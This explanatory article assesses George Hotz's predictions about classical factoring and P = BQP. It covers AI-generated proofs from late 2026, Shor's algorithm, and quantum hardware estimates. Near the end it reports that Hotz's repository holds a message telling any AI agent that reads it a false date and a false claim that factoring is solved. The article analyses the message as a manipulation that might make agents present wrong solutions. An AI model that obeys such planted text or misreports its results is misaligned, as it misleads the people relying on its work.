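Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the argument within two days of the announcement. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained, elementary 18-page proof. They credit the main ideas to themselves but, as Cook notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions. Because people rebuilt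 the argument in several ways within weeks, it is very unlikely to rest on an error that the software missed.

### A gain only for impossibly large formulas

The new algorithm is what computer scientists call galactic, meaning that it beats its rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's settings that the version with the best bound is just an exhaustive search whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions joined by "and"). Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a saving only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for any computer to store.

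The large hidden constants are part of the reason, but the running-time formula itself also improves very slowly as the number of variables grows. Even if the constant were 1, the exponent for a SAT instance with a million variables would still be about 0.71v. At 10^100 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, it would be about 0.36v.

The saving doesn't carry over to all of NP, either. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. To speed up every problem in NP this much, an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in 2^(v^o(1)) steps, and Fortnow says the October result falls far short of this. A new theorem about factoring time builds on the refutation, but the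 time bound it proves isn't polynomial. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow had already written in *Open No More* (2026) that none of OpenAI's earlier results brought a solution closer.

### What remains of the contrast

Hotz wrote only that SAT "may not" have any defined structure, but the refutation still counts against him on this point. In the example above, the total changed with T along a simple curve, and the same kind of curve exists for every 3-SAT formula. The October algorithm therefore uses structure that all formulas share.

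This is mildly encouraging for Hotz's main prediction. He chose SAT as the example of a problem that AI might not be able to crack, and seven months later AI found a saving for SAT that specialists had conjectured to be impossible. If a model can do that, the long human failure to improve on the number field sieve is weaker evidence that no improvement exists. But the saving was the smallest kind that could refute the hypothesis, and Hotz's prediction requires a far larger one for factoring.

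The power index, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced in 1990, makes the difference in size clear. A problem's power index is roughly the smallest number α for which some algorithm solves it in 2^(L^α) steps, where L is the length of the input. The table gives the value that the best known method achieves for each problem.

| Problem | Method | Power index achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | exhaustive search | 1 |
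| 3-SAT | the October 2026 algorithms | 1 |
| Factoring | trial division | 1 |
| Factoring | quadratic sieve (heuristic) | 1/2 |
| Factoring | number field sieve (heuristic) | 1/3 |
| Graph isomorphism | Babai's algorithm | 0 |

By this measure the refutation changed nothing, because dividing the exponent by something like √log v does not change the index. Factoring's index fell from 1 to 1/3 decades ago, without AI. So Hotz is right that the known methods speed up factoring much more than SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm must have an index of 0, but quasi-polynomial algorithms also have an index of 0, so reaching it would not be enough to prove his prediction.

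Stearns and Hunt conjectured that the index of SAT is exactly 1. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to this conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, now that the newer and stronger ETH has failed. They prove that many results that relied on ETH still hold with a tiny loss in the exponent. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm for a planar version of 3-SAT has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √v. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of v^(1/2 − ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The failure of ETH has therefore only slightly weakened the belief that SAT is hard.

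The experts' record with such beliefs is mixed. In his 2016 post Fortnow listed several unproved assumptions that would limit how fast algorithms can be. They included the strong form of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in them, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. In October 2026 AI disproved both the ordinary and strong forms of ETH. Earlier that month OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also checked in Lean.

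## Hotz's stronger claim that quantum computers have no real advantage

Hotz's second claim, that P = BQP, starts from the fact that a quantum computer can factor numbers quickly. Shor's 1994 algorithm does this by finding how often a sequence of remainders repeats.

### Shor's algorithm on the number 15

To factor 15, one chooses a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divides the powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. The fourth power, 7⁴, leaves a remainder of 1, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5, which gives both factors.

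The sieves also end by finding two squares that leave the same remainder, as 49² and 1² do here, and using greatest common divisors to get factors from the pair. Shor contributed a much faster way to find such a pair.

Some starting numbers don't work. *An exploration of the noise sensitivity of the Shor's algorithm* (2025) gives two reasons to start again: the period is odd, or the number raised to half the period is one less than a multiple of N. For example, when N is 15 and the starting number is 14, the remainders alternate between 14 and 1, so the period is 2, and 14 + 1 is N itself. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) puts the chance of failure at no more than one half per attempt, so the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is at least seven in eight.

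Only the search for the period needs a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can quickly find greatest common divisors and calculate any single remainder, even for an exponent with hundreds of digits. But the period for an RSA-2048 number can be almost as large as N itself, so listing the remainders until they repeat would take far too long.

### How interference reveals the period

The quantum computer first puts a row of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, into a combination of many exponents and calculates the remainders for all of them together. For N = 15, the sixteen exponents from 0 to 15 are enough. Suppose it then measures the remainder and gets 4. The combination now contains only the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14, which are four apart. Reading the qubits at this point would give only one of these exponents, at random, and the spacing can't be worked out from a single exponent.

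Before reading them, the computer therefore applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. An amplitude can be pictured as an arrow that can point in any direction. For each possible reading y from 0 to 15, the transform adds up one arrow for each remaining exponent x, rotated by x × y/16 of a full turn. For y = 4, the arrows make 1/2, 1½, 2½ and 3½ turns, so they all point the same way and reinforce one another. For y = 1, they make 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of a turn, so they are evenly spaced around the circle and cancel.

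The only possible readings are 0, 4, 8 and 12, and each is equally likely. If the computer reads 4, the fraction 4/16 reduces to 1/4, and its denominator is the period. A reading of 12 gives 3/4 and the same period. A reading of 8 gives 1/2, but 7² does not leave a remainder of 1, so the period isn't 2 and the computer has to run again. It also has to run again if it reads 0. If the measured remainder had been 13 instead of 4, the possible readings would have been the same.

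For larger numbers the cancellation is less complete, but an ordinary computer can still work out the period from the reading. The number of steps grows roughly as n³ if the machine uses the multiplication method taught in school.

Hotz calls quantum computing "just some sampling thing where the amplitudes cancel out", and that is a fair description of Shor's algorithm.

### The extended Church–Turing thesis

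Hotz argues that lasers and extreme cold cannot put a machine in a different complexity class from balls and levers. This is a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer that can make random choices can simulate any realistic physical computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. The original Church–Turing thesis is only about what machines can compute at all, and quantum computers don't contradict it.

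The extended Church-Turing thesis is reasonable to believe because it holds for every kind of classical machine people have built, mechanical or electronic. Hotz trusts people's deepest intuitions about physics, which quantum computing appears to challenge, according to *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (Aaronson, 2004).

But the comparison with balls and levers leaves out the way amplitudes, the numbers that describe a quantum state, can cancel each other. A general state of n qubits takes 2^n amplitudes to describe, while n balls that can each be in one of two positions take only n bits. That difference alone proves little, because n tossed coins also have 2^n possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and a computer can simulate them by generating n random bits. Sampling doesn't work this well for a quantum machine because the chance of a result depends on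 contributions from a huge number of routes through the computation. These contributions nearly cancel, so a random sample of the routes gives a very poor estimate of what is left over.

The thesis could also be true without P = BQP. If noise or some unknown law of physics makes large quantum computers impossible, then no physical device violates the thesis, and P and BQP can still differ. Recht (2026) takes this view of the hardware in *Cryptopocalypse* and expects that nobody will ever build a quantum computer. The absence of quantum computers would not support Hotz's prediction, which requires a classical algorithm. P = BQP is a mathematical statement about idealised machines, so an argument from physics supports it only if those machines can exist.

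If P = BQP, factoring is in P, and so are the other problems that Shor's algorithm solves, including the one behind elliptic-curve cryptography. A fast factoring algorithm would not prove P = BQP, because nobody knows how to turn every problem in BQP into a factoring problem. For example, predicting how a molecule behaves has no obvious connection with prime numbers. Factoring also has short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. If every problem in BQP could be turned into factoring, all of them would have such proofs, and there is evidence that some don't. Hotz is therefore right that his main prediction doesn't depend on his view of quantum computers.

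### Evidence that a classical trick might exist

Nobody has proved that P and BQP differ. Such a proof would also show that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and nobody has proved even that. This follows because PSPACE contains BQP, since a classical computer can add up the contributions to an amplitude one route at a time and reuse the same memory. Hotz's claim therefore remains possible, but the lack of a proof doesn't make it likely, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ either.

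A better argument for Hotz is that some apparent quantum speed-ups have disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any classical method then known. Two years later Ewin Tang, a student of Aaronson's, found a classical algorithm that is at most polynomially slower. The quantum algorithm required the customer data to be stored in a special form, and Tang showed that a classical program with similar access could sample the most informative entries and do almost as well. Other researchers then used the same approach to match several quantum machine-learning algorithms.

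Tang's method samples from a large table of data and needs that data to follow a few simple patterns. Shor's algorithm takes a single number as input, so there is no comparable table to sample. Tang's result is a good reason to distrust an exponential speed-up that is only a few years old, but researchers have looked for a fast classical alternative to Shor's algorithm for 32 years without finding one.

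In November 2026 AI produced a much more general result. Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) had conjectured in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* that a certain kind of polynomial always has a variable with a substantial influence on its value. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) published a proof found by an unreleased Anthropic model, together with a version checked in Lean.

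The conjecture matters here because it yields a classical simulation. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and looks at the string T times. Its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. A classical program can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly affect the result. For most strings, it has to read only polynomially many bits, but the exponent is high. For T = 10, with an allowed error of 0.1 on 90% of strings, Turturean's formula gives a limit of about 7 × 10^34 bits.

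This is the kind of classical trick Hotz hopes for, but it works only on *most* strings, and the strings that matter for factoring are exceptions because they repeat with a fixed period, which is extremely rare. After the computer scientist Pedro Domingos announced that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", Aaronson (2026) replied in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that, for this reason, the theorem has "zero effect" on Shor's algorithm.

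The theorem also puts Hotz's two claims in tension. He expects factoring to be easy for classical computers because it has structure, but structure also gives quantum computers their largest known advantages. Both kinds of computer could use periodicity, but so far only quantum computers have been able to exploit it fully.

### Oracle separations and their limits

Since proofs about all possible algorithms are out of reach, researchers look for weaker evidence. One common method is to count how many queries an algorithm must make to an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers questions about a hidden function. For some oracles, quantum computers provably need exponentially fewer queries than classical ones. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found the first oracle that separates classical from quantum polynomial time in the 1990s, in the work that defined BQP.

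In 2018, Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved a much stronger separation by finding an oracle for which BQP contains a problem outside PH, the polynomial hierarchy. PH contains P, NP and coNP, as well as questions with several layers, such as whether White has a move that leads to checkmate whatever Black replies. According to *The Acrobatics of BQP* (2021), no known oracle had previously put BQP outside even a fairly small part of PH.

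The problem is a version of Forrelation, which Aaronson introduced in 2009. The task is to determine how closely one hidden function matches the Fourier transform of another. The Fourier transform breaks a function down into its repeating patterns. Raz and Tal constructed pairs of functions that a quantum computer can tell from random ones with a modest but useful advantage. *A stochastic calculus approach to the oracle separation of BQP and PH* (Wu, 2020) explains that the advantage of the circuits corresponding to PH shrinks roughly with the square root of the input's length, while the quantum advantage shrinks only with its logarithm. It follows that with some oracles, P equals NP and quantum computers are still more powerful than classical ones.

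An oracle separation proves that no classical algorithm can match the quantum one *if it treats the function as a black box*. It therefore rules out any general method of matching quantum computers without examining what they compute. But in real problems, the function's formula is available. In Shor's algorithm, the function is the remainder when a power is divided by N, the known number to be factored. A classical algorithm that could only evaluate this function would need around 2^1,000 evaluations to find the period for a typical RSA-2048 number. The number field sieve can factor the number in about 2^117 steps because it uses arithmetic that a black box would hide. So oracle results don't rule out a fast classical factoring algorithm.

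Other oracles make P and BQP equal, such as one that can solve every problem in PSPACE. Oracle results have also misled researchers about interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions an all-powerful prover. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle for which some problems in coNP have no interactive proofs, but within two years Fortnow and others had proved that, without an oracle, every problem in coNP has one.

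Some researchers hoped to get better evidence from a random oracle, which nobody can design to favour one side. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has made that much harder, because they would now have to answer nearly the original question of whether quantum computers have a real advantage. Blanc, Docter and colleagues explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) that showing a quantum advantage on typical inputs with a random oracle would require proving that classical and quantum polynomial time differ, at least for problems that restrict which inputs are allowed.

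### Simulations and sampling experiments

The known ways of simulating quantum computers all become exponentially slow on general circuits. The most direct one stores every amplitude, and 50 qubits have about 10^15 of them. Faster methods use special features of the circuit. One method can handle thousands of qubits if the circuit uses only a limited set of operations, called Clifford gates, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of other gates. Another, tensor networks, works well when the qubits are only weakly linked. Shor's algorithm for an RSA-2048 number needs around a billion gates outside the Clifford set, and it links its qubits strongly.

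Sampling is also hard to simulate for a more theoretical reason. In 2011 Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov studied boson sampling, in which photons pass through a network of mirrors and the experimenter records where they come out. They proved that if a fast classical program could sample from exactly the same distribution, PH would collapse to a few layers, which most theorists think is almost as unlikely as P = NP. Real experiments have errors, so the argument must also cover approximate sampling, which requires two more conjectures. By August 2026 Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung had announced a proof of one of them.

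This counts directly against Hotz, because he bets on a trick "to efficiently simulate that sampling". P = BQP concerns only yes-or-no answers, so it could be true even if sampling is hard.

The experiments have had a mixed history. In 2019 Google announced that its processor had completed in about 200 seconds a sampling task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Better classical methods later cut that estimate so much that the mathematician Gil Kalai, a long-standing sceptic, calls the claim "largely refuted". Newer experiments are much larger. In August 2025 a Chinese team reported boson sampling with 3,050 photons. In *Updates!*, Aaronson relayed the team's claims that this shows a quantum advantage far more clearly than earlier boson sampling did and that no existing tensor-network simulation can match it. He added that checking the output directly would still take exponential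 time. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a calculation on 70 error-corrected qubits with the same drawback.

By August 2026, Aaronson considered quantum advantage "no longer a live question", pending "some breakthrough in complexity theory". He wrote this in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, in response to a 74-qubit physics simulation by IBM and the Israeli company Qedma. A reader objected that classical researchers had paid little attention to that problem, and compared the claim of quantum advantage to claiming that a toaster has a computational advantage at simulating toast.

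The exception Aaronson allows matters more to Hotz's claim than the objection does, because Hotz is betting on such a breakthrough. No experiment of fixed size can exclude it, since P = BQP is about how running time grows with input size. But the experiments show that quantum machines follow the theory at sizes where every known classical method struggles, so Hotz can't count on quantum mechanics failing. He needs a new algorithm, and he doesn't suggest how it might work.

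### Quantum factoring hardware in 2026

Quantum computers are still extremely bad at factoring. IBM researchers factored 15 in 2001. In August 2026, *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* reported factoring 15 again, with six different starting numbers. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) warns that many experiments used the known answer to simplify their circuits. For this reason, Recht rejects a 2026 claim to have factored 21. By comparison, the classical record that Ivezic describes is a 270-digit number.

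Errors are the main obstacle. Each physical qubit is unreliable, so engineers combine many into one dependable "logical" qubit. In a simplified example, *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) uses 4,096 logical qubits to factor an RSA-2048 number, each made of 729 physical qubits, for a total of about three million physical qubits.

More careful estimates have fallen quickly. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå's 2019 design needed 20 million physical qubits, and Gidney reduced this to under a million in 2025. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) gives lower figures for a type of superconducting qubit designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

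| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days |
| Londe, 2026, smallest version | about 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| Londe, 2026, faster version | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

Londe's smallest version assumes that each qubit suffers the suppressed error only about once a century. If the error happens about once an hour, the estimate rises to 45,000 qubits. Other low figures also come with conditions. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a range of about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048, well above the figure in its title.

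AI is also helping to bring quantum factoring closer. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to design a circuit with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, compared with 2.7 billion in the 2019 design. This progress doesn't bring the classical algorithm that Hotz predicts any closer.

Existing machines are far smaller than any of these designs. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports a run by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase with 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The run used 2,132 two-qubit gates, and the researchers did not claim that the whole computation was protected against errors.

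The small numbers factored so far are a poor guide to when this will change. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He expects the factored numbers to be unimpressive until error correction works and then to grow very quickly, so he suggests watching the error rates instead.

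Slow progress with quantum hardware is no evidence for P = BQP. BQP is defined by what an ideal quantum computer could do, and the flaws of real machines don't affect whether a classical algorithm could match it. Factoring an RSA-2048 number on a quantum computer would not disprove P = BQP either, since there might be a fast classical method that no one has found yet.

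## What AI proved about factoring time in late 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems proved three new theorems about how long factoring takes on a classical computer. Each gives an upper bound on the number of steps a particular algorithm needs. None of the bounds is polynomial, and none of the algorithms helps break an RSA key. The theorems are still the closest published results to Hotz's prediction, because AI supplied the ideas as well as the proofs.

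### Deterministic factoring in N^o(1) steps

*A New Provable Factoring Algorithm* (2014), a post on Dick Lipton's blog, calls the gap between proved running times and the faster heuristic ones "the factoring divide".

The strictest rules for proving a factoring algorithm's running time allow no randomness and no unproved assumptions. Harvey and Hittmeir (2021), in *A log-log speedup for exponent one-fifth deterministic integer factorisation*, set out these rules and add that faster algorithms exist if the rules are relaxed or a quantum computer is available. Under these rules, Markus Hittmeir had lowered the exponent of N in the running time from 1/4 to 2/9, and Harvey (2021), in *An exponent one-fifth algorithm for deterministic integer factorisation*, lowered it to 1/5. For a 2,048-bit N, about fifty years of work had reduced the proved bound only from 2^512 steps to 2^410.

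On 29 October 2026, Isaac Rudich and Rousseau replaced the 1/5 with an exponent that shrinks towards zero as N grows, giving a running time written as N^o(1). More precisely, a single algorithm finds the smallest prime factor of any n-bit N within C_k × 2^(n/k) steps for every positive whole number k, where the constant C_k depends only on k. Setting k to 5 gives roughly the old bound, and setting it to 100 gives N^(1/100) times a constant.

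The algorithm's constant factors probably make it impractical. For k = 20 and a 2,048-bit N, 2^(n/k) is about 2^102, which is less than the 2^117 given by the formula for the number field sieve. But the time bound also includes a factor of C_20, and the theorem proves only that this constant exists. C_20 is probably enormous, because the algorithm relies on the counting method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and that method guarantees no saving on any SAT formula small enough to store.

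The ETH method counts the solutions of a formula. Rudich and Rousseau's algorithm uses it to count the divisors of N that begin with given binary digits, which is enough to identify a factor. The theorem doesn't follow automatically from the refutation, because a SAT formula for long multiplication has about n²/4 variables, and an exponent slightly below n²/4 would be far worse than the old n/5.

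In the geohot post, Hotz expected AI to succeed with factoring because factoring "isn't like SAT", but this theorem came from a new way of solving SAT.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced the ideas and the proof. Rudich and Rousseau wrote the formal statement of the theorem, simplified it to 13 lines of Lean, and checked that it meant what they intended. They relied on Lean to check the proof, which is about 35,000 lines long, and did not read it themselves. They finished their note less than 24 hours after the ETH refutations appeared.

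Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated Lean code is real evidence, but that readers should run some tests on it first. In this case, readers can compare the formal statement with the English one by reading just 13 lines, which use only Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.

The theorem still lacks an explanation. Rudich and Rousseau promised a second paper that would go through the proof in detail, and the short human-readable proofs of the ETH refutation that have since appeared should make that paper easier to write. Until someone explains the proof, it is hard to tell how fast the exponent shrinks, or whether a better argument could bring the constants down to a reasonable size.

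Earlier bounds for the older kind of algorithm were N^(1/5) multiplied by a power of ln N. In November 2026, *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* proved a bound slightly below N^(1/5). Without its lower-order terms, the new formula gives about a third of N^(1/5) for a 2,048-bit number, or roughly 2^408 steps instead of 2^410. The N^o(1) bound is far lower for large enough N, but nobody has shown how large N must be.

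### Google's two factoring papers

On 25 November Google Research uploaded six mathematics papers, 274 pages in total, to its public code repository. An AI system called Cogentic wrote them. Google Research and Google DeepMind built the system on Gemini 4, and Faisal says it works like a research group. Some of its agents try to prove a statement, others look for mistakes in the attempts, and an orchestrator sets the strategy and reviews the literature. According to Google, nobody intervened after the initial prompt, which asked for a proof and a Lean version of it.

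Two of the six papers are about factoring. One gives a randomized algorithm with a running time of L_N[1/3], and the other gives a deterministic algorithm. Some news reports treated them as one result. Faisal, for example, reported a single deterministic algorithm with a running time of L_N[1/3]. The clearest news account, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the two papers separately.

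*Unconditional Integer Factorization in Time L_N[1/3, O(1)]*, a 54-page paper, describes the randomised algorithm. Cook explains that it is a Las Vegas algorithm, so its answer is always correct but its running time depends on its random choices. László Babai coined the term in 1979 as a pun on Monte Carlo algorithms, which typically take a fixed time but sometimes give a wrong answer. The distinction matters little for factoring because answers are easy to check.

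The theorem bounds the algorithm's expected time (the average over its random choices) by L_N[1/3, c] for some constant c below 105. This bound holds even for the hardest N.

Earlier proofs had not lowered the exponent below 1/2. Dixon (1981), in *Asymptotically fast factorization of integers*, proved that a randomised algorithm takes an expected L_N[1/2, β] steps for some constant β, whereas every algorithm analysed before had needed a fixed power of N. By 1992 other mathematicians had reduced the constant to 1, which remained the best proven bound for 34 years. Cogentic's proof lowers the exponent to 1/3, which heuristic analysis had already given for the number field sieve around 1990.

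A 59-page paper describes the deterministic algorithm. 杨 calls its running time the first unconditional subexponential guarantee for deterministic factoring. The previous record in this comparison belongs to the N^(1/5) algorithms, which take exponential time.

The other four papers do not directly affect RSA. One improves the proved running time for computing discrete logarithms, the kind of problem elliptic-curve cryptography relies on, but only in number systems that cryptographers stopped using after 2014. The remaining three are about game theory, communication complexity and graph theory.

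Google said that Cogentic had also produced a full Lean version of every proof and that the files would follow in a companion submission. As of 26 November, an independent audit that Faisal cites had found none of these files in the repository. Up to that date, Cogentic had done most of the checking itself. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows why the files would be useful. About 45% of those papers came with Lean code. According to Xena, three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error.

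### A guarantee weaker than trial division

The constant of 105 greatly increases the number of steps because it multiplies the exponent. For a 2,048-bit N, ln N is about 1,420 and its cube root is 11.24. The formula's other factor, (ln ln N)^(2/3), is 3.75, so the product is about 42.1. With the number field sieve's constant of 1.923, this gives e^81, or 2^117 steps. With 105, it gives about e^4424, or roughly 2^6400.

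Trial division, the method taught in school, needs only 2^1024 steps for the same number. Cogentic's guaranteed bound is far worse and is larger even than N³.

The algorithm might take far fewer than 2^6400 steps, because an upper bound can be true and still be far above the actual running time. For example, N steps is a correct upper bound for trial division, which never needs more than about √N. A proof that covers every N uses many inequalities that are looser than necessary, and here that looseness makes the exponent larger. Still, the theorem gives no reason to expect the algorithm to beat the number field sieve.

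Cogentic's proven bound does improve on others for larger numbers. By the same formula, it drops below trial division at about 45,000 bits. Faisal says the method becomes competitive at around 60 trillion bits, citing an audit that puts a crossover there. By calculation, that is where the bound drops below the 1992 bound, L_N[1/2, 1]. A number of that length would take about 7.5 terabytes to store. Cogentic's bound never drops below the heuristic estimate for the number field sieve, because both have an exponent of 1/3 and the sieve's constant is smaller.

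The papers became part of the rumours that AI had broken RSA. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger, responded that they only prove the running time of the existing number field sieve without unproved assumptions, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). He is right that they give no reason to change the recommended RSA key lengths. But their bound has a constant of 105, so it doesn't confirm the usual estimate for the sieve, whose constant of 1.923 remains heuristic.

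Later work reduced the constant in Dixon's result, which suggests that the constant of 105 will come down too. Even a proof with 1.923 would only confirm that the sieve is as fast as people already think.

### The Riemann hypothesis and factoring

The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026, describes how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) extends this to primes in sequences with equal steps, such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … In his post, Cook treats the generalised form as proved too.

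These proofs don't directly make it easier to factor the numbers in RSA keys. Programmers could always use a method that relied on the GRH without waiting for a proof, and a proof doesn't make the method any faster.

A proof of the GRH makes theorems that assumed it unconditional, but mathematicians had already removed the assumption from the most important results on factoring. In 1988 Arjen Lenstra published a randomised algorithm that takes L_N[1/2, 1] steps if the GRH is true, and the 1992 result achieved the same bound without the GRH. An older method due to Daniel Shanks gave a deterministic bound of about N^(1/5) under the GRH, and Harvey matched it in 2021 without that assumption.

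The number field sieve relies on different assumptions. As Cook notes, the fastest factoring algorithms depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures other than the GRH. The main one is about how often the numbers the sieve examines are smooth, and the GRH doesn't settle it.

The GRH does help to remove randomness from some smaller tasks. 杨's article mentions one, constructing quadratic non-residues, which Cogentic's deterministic paper also shows how to do without assuming the GRH. A non-residue of a prime p is a number that has a different remainder from every square when divided by p. For p = 7, squares leave the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 4, so 3, 5 and 6 are non-residues. Random guessing finds one after about two tries on average. If the GRH is true, trying 2, 3, 4 and so on also works, because the smallest non-residue is always below 2(ln p)². For a 1,024-bit prime, that means at most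 about a million candidates. A proof of the GRH makes this search rigorous, so Cogentic's method is less important than it would have been a few months earlier. Neither the search nor Cogentic's method finds the factors of an RSA number.

### From subexponential to polynomial time

The new theorems are hard to compare because "subexponential" has several meanings. In discussions of the ETH it means 2^(o(n)), so the exponent only has to approach zero as a fraction of n. Rudich and Rousseau's theorem meets this condition, since N^(o(1)) is the same as 2^(o(n)).

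Number theorists usually reserve the word for running times of the form L_N[a, c] with a between 0 and 1, which is a much stricter standard. An exponent of n/log₂ n, for example, is an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, but it eventually exceeds n^0.9 or any other fixed power below n itself. Some complexity theorists are stricter still and require the exponent to grow more slowly than every fixed positive power of n, which rules out even the number field sieve.

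杨 described Cogentic's deterministic result as the first of its kind. That makes sense only under one of the stricter definitions, because Rudich and Rousseau had met the looser condition a month earlier.

The table, which ignores lower-order terms, shows how much the differences matter as numbers get longer. Rudich and Rousseau did not prove the second running time, which is only an example of what N^o(1) allows.

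| Running time | Status | Steps at 2,048 bits | Steps at 1,048,576 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(1/5) | proved, deterministic | 2^410 | 2^209,715 |
| 2^(n/log₂ n) | example of N^o(1) | 2^186 | 2^52,429 |
| L_N[1/3, 105] | proved, randomised | about 2^6,400 | about 2^77,000 |
| L_N[1/2, 1] | proved, randomised | 2^146 | 2^4,519 |
| L_N[1/3, 1.923] | heuristic | 2^117 | 2^1,414 |
| n³ | example of polynomial time | 2^33 | 2^60 |

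When a polynomial running time is written as a power of 2, the exponent grows only in proportion to log n. Between the last two columns, the input becomes 512 times longer, and the exponent rises from 33 to 60 for n³ and from 186 to more than 52,000 for 2^(n/log₂ n).

Rudich and Rousseau's theorem is therefore the furthest from polynomial time, although its title sounds the most dramatic. It guarantees that, for large enough n, the exponent is smaller than n/5, n/100 or n/1,000, but it doesn't guarantee an exponent as small as n^0.99. Cogentic's deterministic algorithm would be closer if it is subexponential in the number theorists' sense, but a running time of that form still grows faster than every polynomial.

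The randomised algorithm has the strongest guarantee for extremely large N. The exponent in its running time grows roughly like the cube root of n, apart from a logarithmic factor. For the algorithm to run in polynomial time, the exponent would have to grow only like the logarithm of n.

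## What happened when AI was used to factor numbers

Some people have asked AI to invent a better factoring algorithm and made the search public, but by early December 2026 these searches had not produced one. Others have used AI to run existing algorithms on the kind of numbers that RSA uses. They broke the factoring record twice in September, and in November Google DeepMind reported cheaper attacks on old 1,024-bit keys.

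### Two open searches for an algorithm

Hotz's public repository, *geohot/factoring*, contains a short message to any AI agent that reads it. He tells the agents that the year is 2035, not 2026 as they believe, that polynomial-time factoring has been solved, and that their task is to reconstruct the solution. He adds that they are competing with one another and that history will remember the winner.

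Hotz doesn't explain the false date. He probably used it because language models are trained on many texts that describe fast factoring as an open or hopeless problem, and may therefore give up too soon. The false date could also backfire, since an agent prompted to assume that a solution exists may be more likely to present a wrong one. Multiplication quickly reveals a wrong factor, but there is no such check for the running time. A program that takes exponential time can still factor every number people try it on if those numbers are small.

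The repository's stated goal is a polynomial-time algorithm, but it gives no test for recognising one. In April 2026, about a month after Hotz's post, it contained 16 commits (saved sets of changes) and no releases.

Another public project, agent-factoring, set out to learn whether AI can beat the L[1/3] running time of the number field sieve. This is a lower target than Hotz's, because an algorithm could beat L[1/3] and still be far from polynomial. The project recorded informal barriers, which are unproven reasons to expect an approach to fail. These are weaker evidence than a theorem such as Pomerance's on random numbers that multiply to a square, and they may repeat what specialists already believe, because models learn from the specialists' papers.

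### Epoch AI's automatic test

The research group Epoch AI built an automated factoring test. A contestant submits a program, and a verifier multiplies two random primes, gives the program the product and times it. The contestant chooses the size of the primes, up to about 3,000 bits each. The program has 30 minutes in total for at most 20 numbers and needs to factor only one of them.

The verifier compares the program's time with an estimate of how long the best known method would take on the same kind of number. That method is the quadratic sieve, the number field sieve or, when one prime is much smaller than the other, the elliptic curve method. To pass, the program must be about 160,000 times faster than the estimate. Epoch AI gets this figure by multiplying 16 (to allow for programs using several processor cores), 10 (to allow for errors in the estimate) and 1,000 (the real speedup it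 requires). A program that uses the whole half-hour must therefore factor a number that would take a known method about nine years on one core.

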